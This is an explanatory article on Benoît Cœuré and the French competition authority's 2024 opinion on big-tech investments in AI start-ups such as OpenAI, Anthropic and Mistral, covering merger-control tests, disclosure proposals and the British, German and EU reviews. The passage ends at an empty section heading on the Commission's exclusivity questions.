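# Benoît Cœuré and the French competition authority on big tech partnerships and minority stakes in AI start-ups

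## Cœuré, the French competition authority and the AI deals it examined

Benoît Cœuré is a French economist who has presided over the Autorité de la concurrence, France's independent competition authority, since January 2022. In June 2024 the Autorité published an opinion on generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Part of the opinion concerns investments by the largest technology companies in start-ups that build AI models. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in Mistral AI, a French start-up. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. None of the investors bought a start-up outright, and most of the deals did not go through the review that a takeover would normally face. The Autorité wanted to know whether a small stake, or a long contract for computing power, could still give the investor influence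 over a future rival.

Before he moved to competition law, Cœuré sat on the executive board of the European Central Bank from 2012 to 2019, then ran the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. On 4 December 2026 the French president announced, in the Élysée's *Proposition de renouvellement de Benoît Cœuré à la présidence* (2026), that he intended to keep Cœuré as president of the authority. A committee in each house of parliament must still vote on the renewal, and the two committees can block it if three-fifths of their combined votes are against him.

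### What the Autorité can and cannot do

The Autorité reviews mergers, punishes anticompetitive conduct and issues opinions. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Benoît Cœuré presents the 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it issued a record 328 merger decisions in 2025, along with nine antitrust decisions and 17 opinions. It cleared 94% of the mergers notified that year without asking for commitments and prohibited none. Five of the antitrust decisions imposed fines, totalling €379.3 million.

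Under merger control, companies must report a planned merger or takeover and wait for clearance before completing it. This duty applies only if the buyer gains control and the companies' turnover (yearly sales) exceeds the notification thresholds set by EU or national law. In EU and French law, control means decisive influence, the ability to determine the other company's strategy. The thresholds are based on sales, not the purchase price, so a start-up that investors value in the billions can fall below them if it has few paying customers in the country. If either condition is not met, the companies can usually go ahead without seeking clearance. A company that fails to notify a deal when required risks a fine of up to 5% of its revenue.

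The remaining option is to review deals after the fact. The rules against anticompetitive agreements and against abuse of a dominant position (market power so great that a company can largely ignore its competitors and customers) apply even to deals that never went through merger control. But the authority has to prove an infringement, and by then the companies have long since combined their businesses. In 2025 the Autorité fined a dominant company for a predatory acquisition for the first time, penalizing Doctolib, a platform for booking medical appointments, for buying a rival in 2018.

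The Autorité's opinions are not binding. It can open one on its own initiative to describe a sector, set out the risks it sees and recommend changes. In *Opinion 24-A-05 of 28 June 2024* (2024), the Autorité de la concurrence stated that it was acting in an "advisory and non-legal capacity" and did not rule on whether any practice was lawful. By contrast, it issued a binding decision in March 2024 that fined Google €250 million for breaking earlier commitments to French publishers, in part because Google had trained its chatbot on press content without telling them. The Autorité made no comparable ruling on the investments in OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral in the 2024 opinion, but described the possible risks and promised to keep watching.

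### How the 2024 opinion was made

The Autorité opened its inquiry on 8 February 2024 and took written contributions until 22 March. About 40 companies and other interested parties replied, along with 10 associations. The Autorité's staff also interviewed companies, government departments and foreign competition authorities, including the European Commission, the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which all had their own AI inquiries. At a hearing on 29 May, the Autorité heard Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the telecoms company Orange, the start-up association France Digitale and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are not on that list, though they may have contributed in writing. The inquiry took less than five months, which is quick for a study of an entire sector.

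Cœuré, three vice-presidents and four other members adopted the text. It is therefore the collective position of eight people, although Cœuré presented it to the press and newspapers attach his name to it.

The 2024 opinion describes market participants' fears in detail, mostly through unattributed quotations from people with a commercial interest in its conclusions. Its evidence on the deals themselves is thinner, and the Autorité relied heavily on company announcements and news reports. Its figure for Google's share of Anthropic, for example, is a press estimate, and it warned that its diagram of cross-investments might omit undisclosed stakes. It also wrote that competition authorities had "no clear information on the conditions of the agreements". This seriously limits a study of whether those agreements confer influence, and the Autorité's call for more disclosure follows from it.

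### What Cœuré has said in his own name

In *Artificial intelligence*, a keynote speech at the BIS in Basel on 19 March, before the consultation closed, Cœuré (2024) asked an audience of insurance regulators to imagine 2030 after competition policy had failed. In this scenario, a few technology giants dominate AI services for insurers, and small insurers keep paying excessive prices to the same supplier because its systems do not work with anyone else's. He wanted AI to be "a public square rather than a walled garden", a line he borrowed from the BIS economist Hyun Song Shin. A walled garden is a closed system whose owner decides who can enter and on what terms.

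His main concern in Basel was timing. He conceded that competition authorities had moved too late against the web platforms of the 2010s, and that most of those markets had already tipped, meaning that users had settled on one or two winners. He thought the starting position was worse this time, because a few incumbents with strong market power were already at the centre of generative AI, whereas the web's pioneers had been students working in basements. He then named the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic and the new Mistral partnership, and said that competition authorities had not examined most of them on the substance. He called all of this preliminary, as the consultation still had three days to run.

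Two weeks later, in Brussels on 4 April, he gave a more economic version of the argument in comments on Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI* (Cœuré, 2024). He noted in a footnote to the written text that the views were his alone. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had estimated that AI would raise US productivity by only 0.7%. Cœuré argued that even that figure might be too high, because the necessary inputs (data, computing power, cloud services, skilled staff and money) were already partly in the hands of big technology companies. He described AI as a rare case of a potentially disruptive innovation that incumbents control at an early stage. He was also concerned about democracy, including the manipulation of elections and companies' capture of the regulatory process.

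He was more hopeful about the services that companies build on top of the models. He reasoned that there might be room for many suppliers, because running a model costs far less than training one and different industries would need different data. So far the market has not borne this out very well. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), which covers AI agents (programs that carry out chains of tasks for a user), puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the world market in May 2026. The Autorité found that entry is easier there than in model training, but that newcomers then struggle to reach users.

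Cœuré's most quoted remark, that generative AI could become "the antitrust museum of horrors if left unchecked", appeared in *Le Figaro* on 28 June 2024, the date of the opinion. *Competition & AI*, a special file on the Autorité de la concurrence's website, reproduces it. The remark is conditional, and much more colourful than the opinion the eight members signed. On 11 February 2025, at a business event during the Paris AI summit, he welcomed the release of a capable model by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which said the model had cost little to train. He took this as a sign that an endless race for size was not inevitable, but said it was no excuse for inaction, because intervention comes too late once a market has tipped for good.

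In a speech in Hong Kong on 25 February 2025, *Financial regulation and competition law & policy*, Cœuré (2025) recalled the Autorité's proposal to give AI start-ups easier access to public supercomputers, which would make it cheaper to enter the market and leave them less dependent on the big cloud companies. In May he told a conference that the authority would keep looking into AI, and mentioned the energy that training consumes, according to *AI to remain on French antitrust radar, Cœuré says* (Comte, 2025).

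In July 2026, the Autorité collectively restated its position on stakes and partnerships. *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's press release on its opinion, lists recommendations that include "particular vigilance" over equity investments by major digital companies in competing developers of AI agents, and over partnership agreements between them. The wording is close to that of 2024. Two years later, the Autorité was still concerned about the deals and was still monitoring them rather than ruling on them.

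The G7 countries' competition authorities now regularly discuss the subject too. Their annual meetings on digital markets began with a French initiative in 2019, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). Cœuré attended the October 2024 meeting in Rome, where participants discussed partnerships between digital giants and innovative companies as one of the main competition concerns, the Autorité later reported. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the Autorité and the economy ministry's competition directorate hosted the summit in Paris on 4 December. Its theme was the key inputs into AI, as the title of the Autorité's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) indicates. Cœuré had raised this subject in Brussels in 2024. The Élysée announced his proposed renewal on the evening of the summit.

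### The deals and their terms

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the oldest and largest of the three. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 created a "capped-profit" arm, in which investors could earn a limited return and anything above the limit went to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In January 2023 it announced a further investment of multiple billions of dollars over several years, without giving an exact figure. According to the 2024 opinion, Microsoft also supplied OpenAI with high-performance computing and became its exclusive cloud provider, and in return it could build OpenAI's models into its own products and offer them through Azure, its cloud service.

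Those terms have since changed. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing needs. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a more conventional company that its non-profit still controls. Microsoft kept a minority stake of about 27%, then worth some $135 billion, and dropped the right of first refusal, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

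Anthropic's arrangement with its backers was less exclusive from the start. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion for what it called a "minority ownership position", and Google committed $2 billion for a stake that press reports put at around 10%. Anthropic gained access to both companies' AI chips and cloud customers. At least in principle, it could use one supplier as leverage in negotiations with the other, which OpenAI could not do in 2023. But two direct competitors also held shares in the same developer. Amazon added another $4 billion in November 2024. A year later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic undertook to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure. The three largest cloud companies had then all invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and one of them, Microsoft, was also OpenAI's biggest outside investor.

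The Mistral deal was tiny by comparison. In February 2024 Microsoft put €15 million into the start-up, then less than a year old, through a convertible bond, a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares, often at a price that depends on the next funding round. Until then the lender is a creditor and normally has no shareholder vote. Investors valued Mistral at almost €6 billion in June 2024, and at that price €15 million would buy about a quarter of one per cent of the company. The commercial side of the agreement probably mattered more to both companies. Mistral could train its models on Azure's supercomputers and sell its best ones to Microsoft's business customers through Azure's catalogue.

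Microsoft's investment in Mistral was small, but it still caused a political row. The French government had pushed for lighter rules on AI models during the EU's AI Act negotiations in late 2023, partly so that European companies such as Mistral could compete with American ones. When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft a few weeks after the negotiations ended, critics in France and in the European Parliament asked whose interests that lobbying had served.

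Mistral's later funding has made Microsoft's share look even smaller. Nvidia and the software company Salesforce joined the June 2024 round. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion and became the largest shareholder, with about 11%. Any influence Microsoft has over Mistral must come from the Azure contract, because the bond is far too small to provide it.

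## How a small stake can weaken competition, and the call for disclosure

In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence did not object to these investments in principle. It described them as "essential to the development of the AI sector", because few companies can afford to build a model. The start-up gets money and technology, and the investor gets access to innovations it can use in its own products.

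In a note for the OECD, published as *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), France gave the price of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, as €30,000 to €40,000. Training a large model takes several thousand of them, and five thousand would cost at least €150 million. The €15 million that Microsoft put into Mistral would have bought 500 at most, so the right to train on Azure's machines was valuable to Mistral.

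Partnerships can also help a developer find customers. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), its opinion on AI agents, many companies described partnerships as good for competition, since a developer without its own operating system or office software needs someone else's to reach users. Some of those companies presumably have such deals to defend. The deals can also disappoint developers. OpenAI got ChatGPT built into Apple's Siri assistant in 2024, but the press reported in 2026 that OpenAI was unhappy with how little exposure Apple had given it.

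The 2024 opinion describes the possible harms in little more than a page, and the Autorité did not try to measure any of them. It based some on actual contracts and others only on economic reasoning or statements from companies it did not name.

### What a stake does to the investor's incentives

A company that owns part of a rival shares in the rival's profits. Suppose a customer is worth €100 in profit to whichever company wins it. An investor that owns 27% of the rival, as Microsoft did with OpenAI in October 2025, gets €27 even if the rival wins the customer. Winning is then worth only €73 more than losing, so the investor has less reason to cut its prices or improve its product. Microsoft's Copilot assistant and OpenAI's ChatGPT compete for business customers. With a stake of 0.25%, the investor would get only 25 cents, and the effect would practically disappear. This calculation assumes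 that shareholders receive profits in proportion to their holdings, which was not true of OpenAI's old capped-profit arm.

The Autorité de la concurrence has acted on a similar concern, though in a much simpler market. In 2022 the medical laboratory group Inovie wanted to buy Bio Pôle Antilles and also take a minority stake in Synergibio, Bio Pôle's only private competitor in Guadeloupe and Saint-Martin. The Autorité found, for the first time, that a stake was likely to harm competition even though it would not give the buyer control. To get the purchase cleared, Inovie promised not to take a stake in Synergibio for ten years. By contrast, the Autorité's timeline of generative AI lists 15 new models from more than ten developers in the four and a half months to 24 June 2024.

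An investor may also stop competing altogether, by building its partner's model into its products and giving up on its own. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into Copilot, and it is unclear whether it would otherwise have built a model as good. But Microsoft continued to develop its own models. It already had a family of small models in 2024, and by June 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, it also had models for reasoning, code, images and speech. This harm can also arise without a stake. Apple chose Google's Gemini models to power its new Siri under an ordinary commercial partnership.

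If the investor is also a customer, it has a reason to keep buying from the company it partly owns. Microsoft might stay with OpenAI's models for Copilot even if Anthropic or Mistral offered something better or cheaper, and they would lose the chance to sell to one of the largest buyers. This is plausible for a 27% stake, but the Autorité did not name any developer that had lost business in this way.

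### Exclusive cloud contracts

The concern about exclusivity had the strongest factual basis in 2024, when Microsoft was still OpenAI's only cloud provider. The Autorité reasoned that an exclusivity clause adds to the cloud company's market power, and that it locks the developer in more tightly if the cloud company also has influence through a large investment. Several companies told the Autorité that such agreements were meant to make developers depend on one cloud for both computing power and customers. One warned that a partner's cloud could become the only place to buy certain models, for instance if a minority stake became a majority stake or a full takeover.

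That has not happened so far. By July 2026 OpenAI had computing agreements with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. The Autorité de la concurrence checked which models customers could get through five cloud catalogues on 1 June 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Anthropic's Claude. Amazon and Microsoft both offered OpenAI's GPT-5 and Mistral's largest model, and the French cloud company Scaleway offered the Mistral model too. Of the main models it checked, only Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova, which the cloud companies had developed themselves, were limited to one catalogue.

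This is decent evidence against the concern about exclusive distribution, but it does not settle the question of dependence. A catalogue entry reveals little about the price or the terms. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure also makes it hard for the company to move that spending to another provider, whether or not the contract is exclusive.

### Sensitive information and overlapping stakes

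An investor may learn things about the start-up that competitors would normally keep from each other. The Autorité de la concurrence mentioned business plans, current prices, training settings and methods for cleaning data. The investor can use this knowledge to predict what the start-up will do and adjust its own plans. Companies that can predict each other's next moves may compete less hard without agreeing to, which competition lawyers call coordinated effects.

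A partnership could also expose confidential information about the start-up's customers, such as a software company that competes with Microsoft Office and builds its AI features on OpenAI's models. One company told the Autorité that, without robust safeguards, a cloud partner could see such competitors' prompts, the model's responses and which products they are planning. The Autorité did not report that this had happened, but the worry is reasonable. The size of the stake matters little here, because investors usually get business plans through a board seat or a contractual right to information, and a company that hosts the model may be able to see usage data without owning any shares.

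The Autorité thought that the coordinated effects could be greater where investments overlap, citing Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and Mistral, and Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. One company pointed out that a shared investor may have conflicts of interest, depending on its rights. Microsoft's investments were a weak example in 2024, because it stood to gain very little from Mistral's success. The overlap became more serious in late 2025, when Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic as well. Amazon and Google were the better example from the start. Both sell computing power to Anthropic and develop models that compete with Claude, so information about Anthropic's plans would be useful to either.

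The most sweeping claim in the opinion comes from an unnamed company, which said that the tech giants' investments in new technologies shut out competitors in practice, even when the stakes are small. It accused Microsoft of using its strength in related markets to protect its position in generative AI. The Autorité published the passage as evidence that companies in the sector were worried. The passage confirms this, but it contains no figures and does not confirm that anyone had been shut out.

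### Why the authorities knew so little

Which of these risks a deal poses depends on its terms. An authority would want to know how the partners share profits, whether the investor has a board seat or a veto, what information it receives and whether the cloud contract is exclusive. Companies have to provide this kind of detail when they notify a merger, but most of these investments never went through merger control.

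Press releases are a poor substitute for the contracts, because a partnership can give an investor more influence than its name suggests. The Autorité de la concurrence pointed to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Microsoft had no formal power over OpenAI's decisions, but it was involved in the changes to how the company was run. Around that time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. "We are below them, above them, around them," he added. He was trying to reassure customers, so the interview is weak evidence of what the contract contained, but the Autorité had no contract to read.

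### The remedy: proposal no. 10

The Autorité thought existing law could deal with most of its concerns about these agreements, at least until the EU's top court ruled on a pending case about small mergers. It still wanted more transparency, and its tenth and last proposal builds on an existing reporting duty. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that sets special rules for the largest platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must use a standard form to inform the European Commission when it plans to acquire another company in the digital sector. The Autorité suggested that the Commission could also use this form to ask for the gatekeeper's minority stakes in the same sector as the target company.

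The Commission could do this without new legislation, but a gatekeeper would have to disclose its minority stakes only when it was making an acquisition. Microsoft's investment in Mistral gave it no control and was not an acquisition in this sense, so Microsoft would not have had to report it. If Microsoft had later bought another AI developer outright, it would have had to list Mistral on the form, perhaps years after the original deal. A gatekeeper that only ever took minority stakes would never have to disclose them, which is a large gap because the opinion focuses on companies that invest instead of buying.

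The Autorité de la concurrence also raised a stricter option, though not as one of its proposals. The EU would amend Article 14 to require gatekeepers to report all such stakes in any digital sector, not only in AI. They might also have to declare exclusivity agreements with the start-up. To avoid excessive paperwork, the duty could be limited by criteria like those the Commission proposed in a July 2014 White Paper.

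The 2014 plan covered minority stakes in a competitor or in a company at another level of the same supply chain. An investor would have had to report a stake of around 20% or more. It would have had to report a stake between 5% and around 20% only if it also gained, for example, a board seat, access to commercially sensitive information, or enough votes to block decisions in practice. It would not have had to report a stake below 5%. The next Commission shelved the plan.

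### The 2014 criteria applied to three investments

Microsoft's investment in Mistral would have fallen well below the 5% threshold. Its bond was worth about 0.25% of the company at the June 2024 valuation, and Microsoft would have had to invest about €300 million, 20 times as much, to reach 5%. Extra rights make no difference below that level, so the Azure contract would not have made the deal subject to review. The stricter option would cover the investment only if the EU left out the 2014 criteria and counted a convertible bond as a stake.

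Google's estimated 10% of Anthropic falls in the middle band. The two companies compete, and Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, so they have the required connection. The duty to report would then depend on whether Google had a board seat, a blocking position or access to sensitive information. Outsiders cannot see these terms. Google would have had to apply the test itself, and the Commission would have had little means of checking if Google decided that it had nothing to report.

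Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI would be large enough by itself to require reporting. This was less obvious in June 2024, when OpenAI still had its capped-profit structure, because a right to a limited return does not clearly correspond to a percentage shareholding. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could try to structure its investment similarly.

So the criteria work best for the OpenAI deal, which was already the industry's most famous partnership and which competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic were already examining. They miss the deal that caused the political row in France. A test based on shareholdings works well enough for ordinary companies, but an AI developer may depend on an investor mainly because it rents that investor's computers.

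Both versions of the remedy also leave out some of the biggest investors. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The list does not include Nvidia, which has invested in Mistral and agreed to invest in Anthropic, or ASML, Mistral's largest shareholder. Nvidia's absence is awkward for the Autorité, which had reported concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The 2014 plan was part of general merger control and would not have been limited to gatekeepers.

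### What became of the proposal

The European Commission is not pursuing the stricter option for now. In April 2026 it completed its first review of the DMA and concluded that the law "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that many of those consulted had asked the Commission to extend the rules to AI and cloud computing, but it decided to concentrate on enforcing the existing ones. The next review is due in 2029, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Proposal no. 10 itself requires a new form but no change in the law. It is unclear whether the Commission has changed the form or rejected the proposal.

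France does not seem to have pushed hard for disclosure. Its November 2025 note, published by the OECD, mentioned minority stakes in a single sentence and briefly repeated the concerns about exclusivity and about Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave. The two proposals it highlighted were about public supercomputers, which is partly explained by the meeting's subject, AI infrastructure. France also mentioned that in September 2025 it had sent the Commission several ideas for changing the DMA, but it linked them only to cloud computing.

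By July 2026 the Autorité de la concurrence had stopped asking for disclosure in its formal recommendations. In its opinion on AI agents, it described a sector still full of partnerships, which it sorted into deals for computing power, data and access to customers. It still called for vigilance, but none of its six recommendations would require an investor to report a stake. It said that most of the companies it consulted wanted stable rules, and that new legislation would take too long in such a fast-moving field. It preferred to use existing powers, and cited the emergency measures that the Italian authority and the Commission had imposed on Meta for keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. That case is not a close parallel, because Meta's competitors knew they had lost access and could complain, whereas the terms of an investment may be known only to the companies that signed it.

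## When a partnership counts as a merger: Microsoft–OpenAI and Microsoft–Mistral

The investor's lawyers first decide whether a stake in an AI developer must be notified, because the authorities usually do not have the contract. The Autorité explained in its 2024 opinion how it would check the lawyers' conclusion.

### The French and EU test

Decisive influence can come from shares, contracts or other means, and neither French nor EU law sets a minimum shareholding. The Autorité de la concurrence first asks whether the investor's rights go beyond those that minority shareholders normally get to protect their money, such as a veto over winding up the company. A veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers usually amounts to control, because the company cannot set its strategy without the investor's consent. A right to appoint certain executives or a special agreement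 among shareholders can also give an investor control.

The Autorité also looks at the wider relationship. It is more likely to find that an investor has control if the investor is the only shareholder from the industry and the others are purely financial, or if the two companies have exclusive contracts. The Autorité said that for generative AI it could pay particular attention to the special influence of big technology companies, and to exclusive agreements on cloud services or distribution. This test therefore suits AI deals better than the 2014 disclosure criteria, which depended mainly on the size of the shareholding.

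The change of control must also be lasting. An investor that gets its way once, during a crisis, has not necessarily acquired the company.

Notification also depends on the companies' sales. In 2024 a deal needed French clearance if the companies had combined worldwide sales above €150 million and at least two of them each had sales above €50 million in France. The main EU test required combined sales of €5 billion worldwide, and €250 million in the EU for each of at least two companies. Microsoft easily exceeds these amounts, but a start-up may not have enough sales to be the second company. OpenAI earned most of its early revenue after December 2022, and authorities normally use the last full year's accounts, so the January 2023 investment would probably have fallen below the thresholds even if it had given Microsoft control. Mistral was less than a year old when Microsoft invested.

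In France, a company that fails to notify a merger, or notifies it but completes it before it is approved, can be fined up to 5% of its French revenue. Under EU rules the maximum is 10% of worldwide revenue. The Autorité told companies to keep checking whether they must notify as their stakes and contracts change, since a partnership can turn into control years after the first investment.

British law sets a lower bar, because the CMA can review a deal that gives the investor only material influence, meaning it can influence the other company's policy but not determine it. The two higher levels are de facto control, where the investor can determine policy in practice, and full legal control. Moving from one level to the next counts as a new deal. The CMA also needs a sufficient link to the UK, through either the target's UK turnover (more than £70 million in 2024) or a combined 25% share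 of supply. It normally has four months after a deal becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation.

### Gillette's bonds and Microsoft's

In exceptional cases, a company can have decisive influence over another without owning any of its shares. The Autorité de la concurrence gave the example of Gillette, which held convertible bonds in Eemland, the owner of the competing razor brand Wilkinson, one of Gillette's main rivals. The bonds carried no votes, but Gillette also had agreements that let it influence Wilkinson's commercial policy. In an opinion of 15 October 1991, the Conseil de la concurrence, the Autorité's predecessor, concluded that the bonds and the agreements gave Gillette decisive influence and that the deal should be analysed as a merger.

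Microsoft's deal with Mistral looks similar in form. It combined a convertible bond with commercial agreements, and both companies develop AI models. But the result would be the same only if the agreements let Microsoft steer Mistral's business. They might, for example, give Microsoft the right to approve Mistral's contracts with other cloud companies, or a say in its prices or in which models it releases. Or Mistral might depend so heavily on Azure, or on Microsoft's money, that it could not realistically refuse Microsoft's demands.

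The CMA checked most of these points in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). Microsoft bought €15 million of a €120 million bond issue, less than Nvidia did. At Mistral's valuation at the time, about $2 billion, Microsoft's bonds would convert into a stake of less than 1%. Microsoft had no special voting rights, vetoes or board seat, and other shareholders held an absolute majority of the votes.

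Azure was to supply only a relatively modest part of the computing power that Mistral had under contract. Mistral could sell its models elsewhere and already did so through Amazon and the data company Snowflake. Neither the computing agreement nor the distribution agreement required Mistral to get Microsoft's consent for its decisions. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had not even acquired material influence. The French test requires decisive influence, which is a higher standard, so the partnership would almost certainly not have met it either. The CMA redacted the length of the contracts and the amounts of computing involved, so outsiders cannot check Azure's share, but the CMA had the figures.

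The bond was due to turn into shares at Mistral's next funding round, which took place in June 2024. Microsoft presumably became a small shareholder then, with voting rights but far too few shares to matter.

The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral from 24 April to 9 May 2024, formally opened its inquiry on 16 May and closed it the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). Microsoft welcomed the finding that its "fractional investment" was not a merger or acquisition, according to Neowin's *Microsoft's partnership with AI startup Mistral avoids probe by UK's CMA*. Mistral had made its own submission on whether the CMA could review the deal.

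The European Commission had reacted first. On 27 February 2024, the day after the companies announced the partnership, a spokesperson said that the Commission had received a copy of the agreement and would analyse it. This was only a commitment to read the contract, although news reports made it sound like an investigation. The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings or published any finding on the deal. In September 2024, three of its officials cited the Mistral deal in *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024) as an example of a small developer securing computing power through a partnership. They saw both benefits and a risk of dependence in such deals.

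### Three authorities look at OpenAI

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was a much more serious question. The 2024 opinion used public evidence, namely Microsoft's part in the board crisis of November 2023 and Nadella's boast about how closely his company surrounded OpenAI. The contracts provide mixed evidence under the French criteria. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes an investor with $13 billion in the company by January 2023, but with no right to appoint a director and with voting rights limited mostly to typical investor protections. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the non-profit, but it never did. However, Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had an exclusive licence to most of its technology. Commercially, the arrangement was closer to Gillette than the Mistral deal was.

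Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, was the first to reach a conclusion. Its president, Andreas Mundt, had warned in September 2023 that AI cooperation agreements could be "mergers in all but name". German law also sets a lower bar than French and EU law for what counts as a merger, requiring only a material competitive influence. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, published on 15 November 2023, the Bundeskartellamt assumed that Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest.

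That was not enough to require notification, because OpenAI also needed to have substantial activities in Germany, and it had none until 2023. Strengthening an existing link can count as a new merger, so the authority checked whether Microsoft's influence had grown by then. It found no increase, despite the multi-billion-dollar investment that January. Two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Mundt said he would look again if Microsoft's influence increased.

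The board crisis prompted the other two reviews. The European Commission (2024) announced on 9 January that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment under the EU merger rules. In April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the Commission would first have to find "a change of control on a lasting basis". Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in a speech on 28 June 2024 that, after a thorough review, the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control (republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024).

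Vestager was closing a workshop at which Cœuré had also spoken, on the day the Autorité published its opinion, which still lists the Commission's review as ongoing. The Commission has never published a reasoned decision on the question, so it is hard to tell how it weighed the cloud contract against Microsoft's lack of formal rights. Vestager had sounded more final, but Kowalski and colleagues wrote in September that the conclusion was preliminary and that the Commission was keeping the partnership under close scrutiny.

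### What the CMA found inside the partnership

The CMA took much longer and published far more. It asked for comments on 8 December 2023 and announced its decision on 5 March 2025. By then it had read internal documents from both companies, which the Autorité could not do for its opinion.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. This admission did Microsoft little harm, because the deadline for reviewing the 2019 deal had long passed and only a step up from material influence to de facto control would count as a new merger. The CMA had decided in 2019 that the investment wasn't worth investigating because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. It looked again in February 2023, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note, and decided that the new agreements had not changed the position. In Britain, as in Germany, a lower legal test was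 of little use because Microsoft had gained its influence before OpenAI had a significant product.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. In September 2024 it changed its account, listing five critical inputs that Microsoft could use as leverage and giving examples of how it had done so. OpenAI was probably already renegotiating the partnership by then, and had an interest in making the old terms look restrictive.

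The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in OpenAI's board crisis. Many people thought the crisis had settled whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI* treated Microsoft's apparent power to decide who ran its partner as a clear sign of de facto control. The CMA found, however, that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to the partnership and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing it. Microsoft had little direct contact with the board afterwards. It did hire Altman for a few days and offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA accepted that he might not have returned without this support. But most of the staff had also threatened to resign, and Microsoft's views on the new board, which reached OpenAI through Altman, were not decisive.

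The CMA found stronger evidence of influence in the partnership's everyday running. Microsoft's position as cloud supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a developer whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the developer built its product on OpenAI's public interface instead. The CMA blacked out Microsoft's response, so it is unclear whether Microsoft blocked the plan. The episode is still more concrete than anything in the 2024 opinion about how a partner might use its position against competitors.

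But OpenAI had repeatedly acted on its own. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, partly from new investors, made an agreement with Apple, and added ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's equivalent. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board, but it gave up that right in July 2024. In January 2025 the companies loosened the exclusive cloud contract, although OpenAI still had to use Azure for its API business, which lets other companies build products on its models.

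The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It said the recent changes had been particularly important to its decision. The outcome might have been different a year earlier, when OpenAI still depended on Microsoft for all its computing power. By taking 15 months, the CMA gave the companies time to change their arrangement. It made no finding on whether the partnership harmed competition, and stressed that closing the case did not mean there were no concerns.

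Critics suspected political pressure. The government wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and six weeks before the decision it had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. In TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*, the campaign group Foxglove accused big technology companies of convincing the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. TechRadar also noted that the decision came a day after the inquiry formally opened. This is weak evidence of haste, because the CMA had followed the same one-day timetable for Mistral in 2024 and had gathered its evidence beforehand in both cases. The new cloud terms gave the CMA a respectable legal reason to stop, but so much of the decision is blacked out that we can't easily judge how close it was.

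The Autorité does not appear to have opened a case on either partnership. Its opinion lists the German, EU, British and American inquiries but no French one. OpenAI's sales in France may have been too low for French merger control to apply, and the Commission would have handled the case if it had met the EU thresholds.

### The Commission's questions about exclusivity

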